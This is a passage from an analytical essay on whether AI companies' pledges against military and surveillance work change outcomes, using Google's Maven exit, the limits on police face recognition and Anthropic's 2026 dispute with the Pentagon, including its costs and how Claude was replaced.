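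Displacement could distort the result. If a vendor without a ban fills an order that a vendor with a ban refused, the ban raises the comparison group's sales, and the ban's effect on developers looks larger than it is. The researchers should therefore also count the total number of systems the police bought.

Researchers could run a similar test in reverse by comparing OpenAI's military work before and after it deleted its ban in January 2024, or Google's before and after it did so in February 2025, with that of companies that never had such a ban. But only a few companies have deleted one, the Pentagon's demand for AI from all these companies grew, and much of the work is secret. Public records would also omit quiet refusals, such as Google's exit from the drone-swarm contest. A company that wanted a fair test could give independent researchers confidential access to its records of bids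 and rejected deals.

An experiment could avoid some of these problems. Researchers could pay several hundred professional developers to do the same task, such as adding a feature that tracks named people across camera footage, and randomly assign each developer general values only, a specific ban, or the same ban plus a reviewer who must approve the finished work. They would examine what the developers built, which is better evidence than what developers say they would build. This would separate the effect of a ban's wording from the effect of enforcing it, but only for developers, and wouldn't show how a chief executive responds when a $200 million contract depends on dropping the ban.

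## Two arguments that pledges change little: reputation and replacement

Nobody has run such a study, so people argue about pledges from individual cases. Sceptics say that companies make pledges mainly to protect their reputations, and that even a sincere refusal achieves little because a rival will do the work instead.

### Are pledges mainly for show?

The argument about reputation has three premises and a conclusion:

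1. Companies make pledges when they are under pressure.
2. They word the pledges loosely, which leaves room for work they want to do.
3. They drop the pledges when keeping them becomes expensive.
4. So pledges mainly protect reputations.

Google's 2018 exclusions fit every step of the argument. Google adopted them after staff protested Project Maven, worded the weapons ban so that it depended on a technology's "principal purpose", and deleted the ban five months before signing a Pentagon contract.

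Some critics go further and accuse companies of ethics washing, which means using ethical statements to gain trust or prevent regulation without changing conduct. A sale that breaks a company's own ban doesn't prove this, because the company may have meant the ban and failed to enforce it. The public record would look much the same in both cases, so outsiders need to know what happened inside the company to tell them apart.

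| Evidence | Suggests ethics washing | Suggests a sincere pledge that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Who applied the ban | Nobody in particular | A team that lacked information or authority |
| What managers discussed in private | How the pledge would look | Which deals it ruled out |
| Attitude to outside checks | Cited the pledge as a reason to avoid them | Accepted them |
| Response to a breach | Narrowed the definition | Admitted it and changed the procedure |

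None of this is conclusive. A company may narrow a definition because the old one was unworkable, as OpenAI said of its ban on all military uses. Most of the evidence also stays private until a leak or a lawsuit reveals it.

Alphabet's board probably came closest to ethics washing when it cited Google's AI principles as a reason not to audit military and surveillance uses, even though Google had already removed the bans on both. Microsoft's conduct over Unit 8200 looks more like weak enforcement of a sincere ban. Microsoft missed the surveillance in its first review but later cut off services and changed how it vets security deals.

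### Where the premises are weak

Pressure came before many pledges. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft announced limits on face recognition during the protests of June 2020. But Anthropic's two exclusions were in its government terms from the start, when it was trying to win military customers. And a promise made under pressure can still change a product. Governments often pass safety laws only after a disaster, and factories still have to obey them. Even if Amazon halted police use of face comparison only to improve its reputation, it gave up those sales.

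A company that wants credit for a ban risks its reputation if it breaks the ban. But that incentive lasts only while people are watching, and it rewards the part of the work they can see. That may be why Amazon's announcement was broader than its terms of service.

The sceptic's strongest premise is that pledges are loosely worded. IBM had given up only "general purpose" software, so it could still build a face-matching system for the British government. OpenAI's published contract clauses are narrower than its public limits. Some pledges are clearer, such as Microsoft's ban on face recognition for US police departments, which leaves little to interpret. Even a loose ban can stop the most obvious cases. Google's exclusions left room for Project Nimbus, but for years Google avoided work like Maven.

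Google, OpenAI and Meta loosened their rules when the rules got in the way of government work. This shows a limit on what they were willing to give up to keep those rules, though not necessarily a low one. A pledge that survives isn't necessarily evidence that pledges change what developers build, because perhaps nobody has offered the company enough money to drop it. The useful cases are those where a company kept a ban despite expecting a large loss.

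### What Anthropic lost and gained

In court filings from March 2026, summarised in The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*, Anthropic's chief financial officer said that the government's actions could cut that year's revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The company's head of public sector expected it to lose more than $150 million in annual revenue from the Pentagon immediately.

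According to Anthropic's chief commercial officer, one partner switched to a rival's model for work at the Food and Drug Administration, which removed more than $100 million in expected sales. Talks with financial institutions, worth about $180 million, ran into trouble. Another customer paused a $15 million contract, and a financial technology firm halved a $10 million one. These deals total about $300 million, though much of that was in doubt rather than lost. More than 100 business customers also contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it.

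The executives were asking a court to block the designation, so they had a reason to estimate high. Revenue did not collapse as they had feared. Anthropic's run rate, which projects recent revenue over a full year, rose from about $14 billion in February to $47 billion by the time it filed confidentially for a share sale, according to Particle News. It reached $65 billion at the end of July (凤凰网, a Chinese news site, *太猛！Anthropic年化营收攀升至650亿美元*, 2026) and about $81 billion at the end of October (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). The company was also profitable on an adjusted basis in the third quarter (Dina, *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*, 2026).

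The $150 million was therefore about 1% of the run rate in February and about 0.2% by October. These small shares don't show that the refusal cost Anthropic little. Businesses were buying AI very quickly in 2026, and Anthropic might have grown even faster with the Pentagon's goodwill. A judge also blocked the wider boycott within weeks, so Anthropic never felt its full effect.

Anthropic gave up mostly future business. Its annualised public-sector revenue had quadrupled between December and January, and it expected billions within five years. By October, government agencies provided less than 1% of its revenue, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026).

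Anthropic may face further consequences for its stance on AI safety. It warned investors that the stance could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). The warning had some basis in recent events, although companies selling shares list every risk they can think of. In June, a government export-control order forced Anthropic to shut down its two most advanced models for a time. The order may have been unrelated to the Pentagon dispute, but Hegseth used it to post that the department had thrown Anthropic out "forever" and that each day proved it right (Fortune (2026)).

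Sceptics can argue that the refusal was good publicity and that Anthropic came out ahead, and perhaps it did. But a refusal is evidence of commitment to the extent that the company expected it to hurt. When Anthropic decided in February, the government was threatening to cut it off from every military supplier, and the company couldn't have counted on a court order or a sixfold rise in revenue.

### Consumers, businesses and investors

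Consumers and business customers reacted in opposite ways. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) found that Americans uninstalled ChatGPT nearly four times as often on 28 February as on the day before. Claude went to the top of Apple's US App Store that weekend. Individuals risk little by switching chatbots, but a bank that builds its software on Claude has to consider whether Anthropic will still be in trouble with the government next year.

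*Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI replaced Anthropic on a deal worth up to $200 million. The boycott probably did OpenAI little harm. A large percentage rise in one day's uninstalls can be a small number of people, and ContentGrip's *ChatGPT uninstalls spike after OpenAI's defense partnership sparks backlash* reports that ChatGPT still had 250.5 million daily mobile users. OpenAI amended the contract within days but kept it.

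About three months after the designation, investors put $65 billion into Anthropic at a valuation of roughly $965 billion. This suggests that a fight with the Pentagon needn't cut a company off from funding. It is weak evidence that investors reward ethics, since they were presumably paying for growth.

Companies that had made no pledge were also harmed. Four technology trade associations told the appeals court in April that firms had lost contracts, frozen partnerships and faced having to rebuild products that contained Claude (TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026)). They warned that technology companies might reconsider selling to the government at all.

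### Letters and resignations

Employees at Anthropic's rivals tried to stop the Pentagon from playing the companies off against each other. Nolan (2026), in *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a ‘liar’ with a ‘God complex’*, reports that more than 100 Google workers wrote to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, on 26 February to ask for limits on Gemini similar to Anthropic's. More than 330 employees of Google DeepMind and OpenAI signed an open letter urging their leaders to follow Anthropic. They wrote that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in", and that this would work only if none of them knew where the others stood.

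On the same day, Altman told OpenAI's staff that he would push for the same limits as Anthropic. The letters may have encouraged that, though he had his own reasons to reassure people. OpenAI signed a day later. Google signed its contract in April despite a larger letter, and the later resignations of DeepMind researchers didn't reverse it.

Staff persuaded Google to give up a single contract in 2018. In 2026 they were asking their employers to reject terms that the Pentagon wanted from everyone, while competitors were ready to accept them. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported on 19 February that three other leading laboratories were already negotiating with the Pentagon.

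Employers can replace engineers as well as contracts, so a resignation rarely stops a project unless many people leave together. Resignations can still inform the public. Much of what outsiders know about Nimbus, Unit 8200 and Google's classified deal came from people who left or leaked documents. Without them, it would be much harder to tell whether a pledge failed because it was ethics washing or because of bad luck.

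### If one company refuses, will another build it?

The replacement argument is that if a company refuses to build something a client wants and can pay for, another company will build it, so the refusal only changes who gets paid. This argument doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

Even then, the pledge has changed what the refusing company builds, but not whether the product exists, which is what the people it is used on care about. Companies also use the replacement argument to justify taking the work, saying that a careful supplier is better than a careless one. That has some force if the careful supplier imposes limits the other wouldn't, but without that condition the argument justifies almost any sale.

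### An illustration with invented numbers

If the probability that a rival builds the product instead is *p*, a refusal prevents the product with probability 1 − *p* and otherwise only delays it.

Suppose an army wants a system that it would use for ten years, or 120 months. There is a 90% chance that a rival supplies it, 8 months late. The refusal has a 10% chance of preventing all 120 months of use and a 90% chance of preventing 8, so on average it prevents

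0.1 × 120 + 0.9 × 8 = 19.2 months,

or 16% of the total. More than half of that comes from the unlikely case in which nobody else steps in.

The value of *p* depends on how many rivals there are. If four companies could do the work and each has an independent 50% chance of accepting it, the chance that at least one accepts is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%. If two of them commit to refusing, it falls to 75%. The chance of preventing the product has gone from about 6% to 25%, which is the sense behind the employees' open letter. (Real companies aren't independent. A contract is more tempting when fewer firms are bidding for it, but it is also easier to refuse when others have refused.)

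### Maven and police face recognition

Project Maven supports the sceptics' case. Google left, other contractors carried on, and the programme grew. By September 2026, the Maven Smart System had replaced "six, eight, ten" other military data systems, according to the Pentagon's AI chief (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

Anthropic eventually supplied some of the software. The military used Claude to sort satellite images and drone footage and to help identify possible targets, according to *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of BBC reporting. This is close to the work Google's staff had objected to, but Anthropic's exclusions allowed it because they ruled out only weapons that take people out of the decision.

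It is hard to say whether Google's exit made Maven slower, more expensive or worse. The Pentagon lost one of the strongest AI companies of the time, which may have delayed it by a year or two. But any delay was over long before 2026, and Google now sells its models to the Pentagon.

Rivals were already selling face recognition to police before June 2020, and they carried on afterwards. They included specialists such as NEC and Idemia, as well as Clearview AI, which matches faces against billions of photographs copied from the web. In 2023 Clearview's chief executive claimed that US police had run nearly a million searches with its software.

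A department that lost access to Amazon's service could therefore buy a replacement quickly. The replacement wouldn't necessarily have been worse, since NEC's software had done very well in US government accuracy tests, but it may have been more expensive. One sheriff's office in Oregon reportedly paid Amazon about $7 a month for its searches. For some small departments, losing a very cheap and easy service could have mattered more than losing the technology.

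Clearview's methods also caused more alarm than Amazon's, because the people in its database had never agreed to be there. The withdrawals may have left the public worse off if they sent some departments to Clearview, but nobody has good figures on how many switched.

Body cameras went differently, because Axon dominates that market, whereas Amazon, IBM and Microsoft were three sellers of face recognition among many.

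### Replacing Claude at the Pentagon

The Pentagon was unusually dependent on Anthropic, so the dispute was a hard test of the replacement argument. Until shortly beforehand, Claude was the only AI model authorised for classified work. Michael recalled a "whoa moment" when the department's leaders realised that they had no alternative (Fortune, 2026).

The Pentagon's move off Anthropic's products took about seven months. In mid-March its chief digital and AI officer said it would take more than a month to start moving off the products in use in Iran (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). Parameter reported an estimate of 12 to 18 months for the full replacement. By mid-June the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows, and by 10 September Michael said it had moved about 90% of those on classified systems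 (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

The BBC's sources said that the military was still using Claude in early October, including in operations against Iran. The Pentagon then confirmed that it had stopped. It missed its own six-month deadline by more than a month but finished at least four months sooner than the pessimists had predicted.

The cost isn't public. A contractor's chief executive called it "substantial" (Fine Day Radio), and a former defence official told the BBC that such systems aren't plug-and-play and would be painful to remove.

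The evidence on quality is mixed. In March, Pentagon staff and contractors told Reuters that Claude was better than the alternatives, and some put off removing it in the hope of a settlement (Air Force Times (2026)). In September, Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok, xAI's model, much faster than either. But he was not a neutral source, since he had led the fight against Anthropic, and a newer ChatGPT should outperform an older Claude.

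Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home accomplished as much as four hours on government systems, but blamed the difference on missing features, such as the ability to build agents. Lacking those features would slow down any model.

The Pentagon took months to replace Claude, but by the autumn there was no obvious loss of quality. Outsiders can't tell whether it has used the replacement models, whose known terms are looser, for anything Anthropic had forbidden.

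The Pentagon also depends less on any one supplier. Michael said his "number one idea" was to have multiple models. Generals were calling small AI firms by April (Stone, 2026, *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals*). At the end of August, ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on the department's AI portal (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). The next supplier to refuse will have less leverage than Anthropic had, and in that respect Anthropic's refusal may have weakened later ones.

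### Can one refusal change the rules?

Defenders of refusal reply that the replacement argument assumes the law and other companies' behavior won't change. A company that publicly refuses gives legislators an example, gives rivals' employees something to ask for, and makes it less embarrassing for the next company to refuse. A fall in *p* from 90% to 70% on the next ten contracts could matter more than the contract the company turned down.

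A little evidence supports this. For example, OpenAI added a clause on purchased data after Amodei's complaint. The trade associations, whose members include many firms with no such exclusions, defended a supplier's right to argue over terms without the government calling it a security risk.

The record on legislation is poorer. Congress still hasn't passed the face recognition rules that Amazon hoped its halt would allow time for.

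A refusal can also set a precedent that discourages later ones. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI policy at Cambridge, told Nolan before the deadline that a Pentagon victory would harm companies' ability "to hold to ethical standards". *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the appeals court has since upheld the exclusion because the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might redesign Claude to stop it doing national security work. If that ruling stands, every supplier will know that refusing can lead to exclusion, and *p* is probably higher for the next refusal than for this one.
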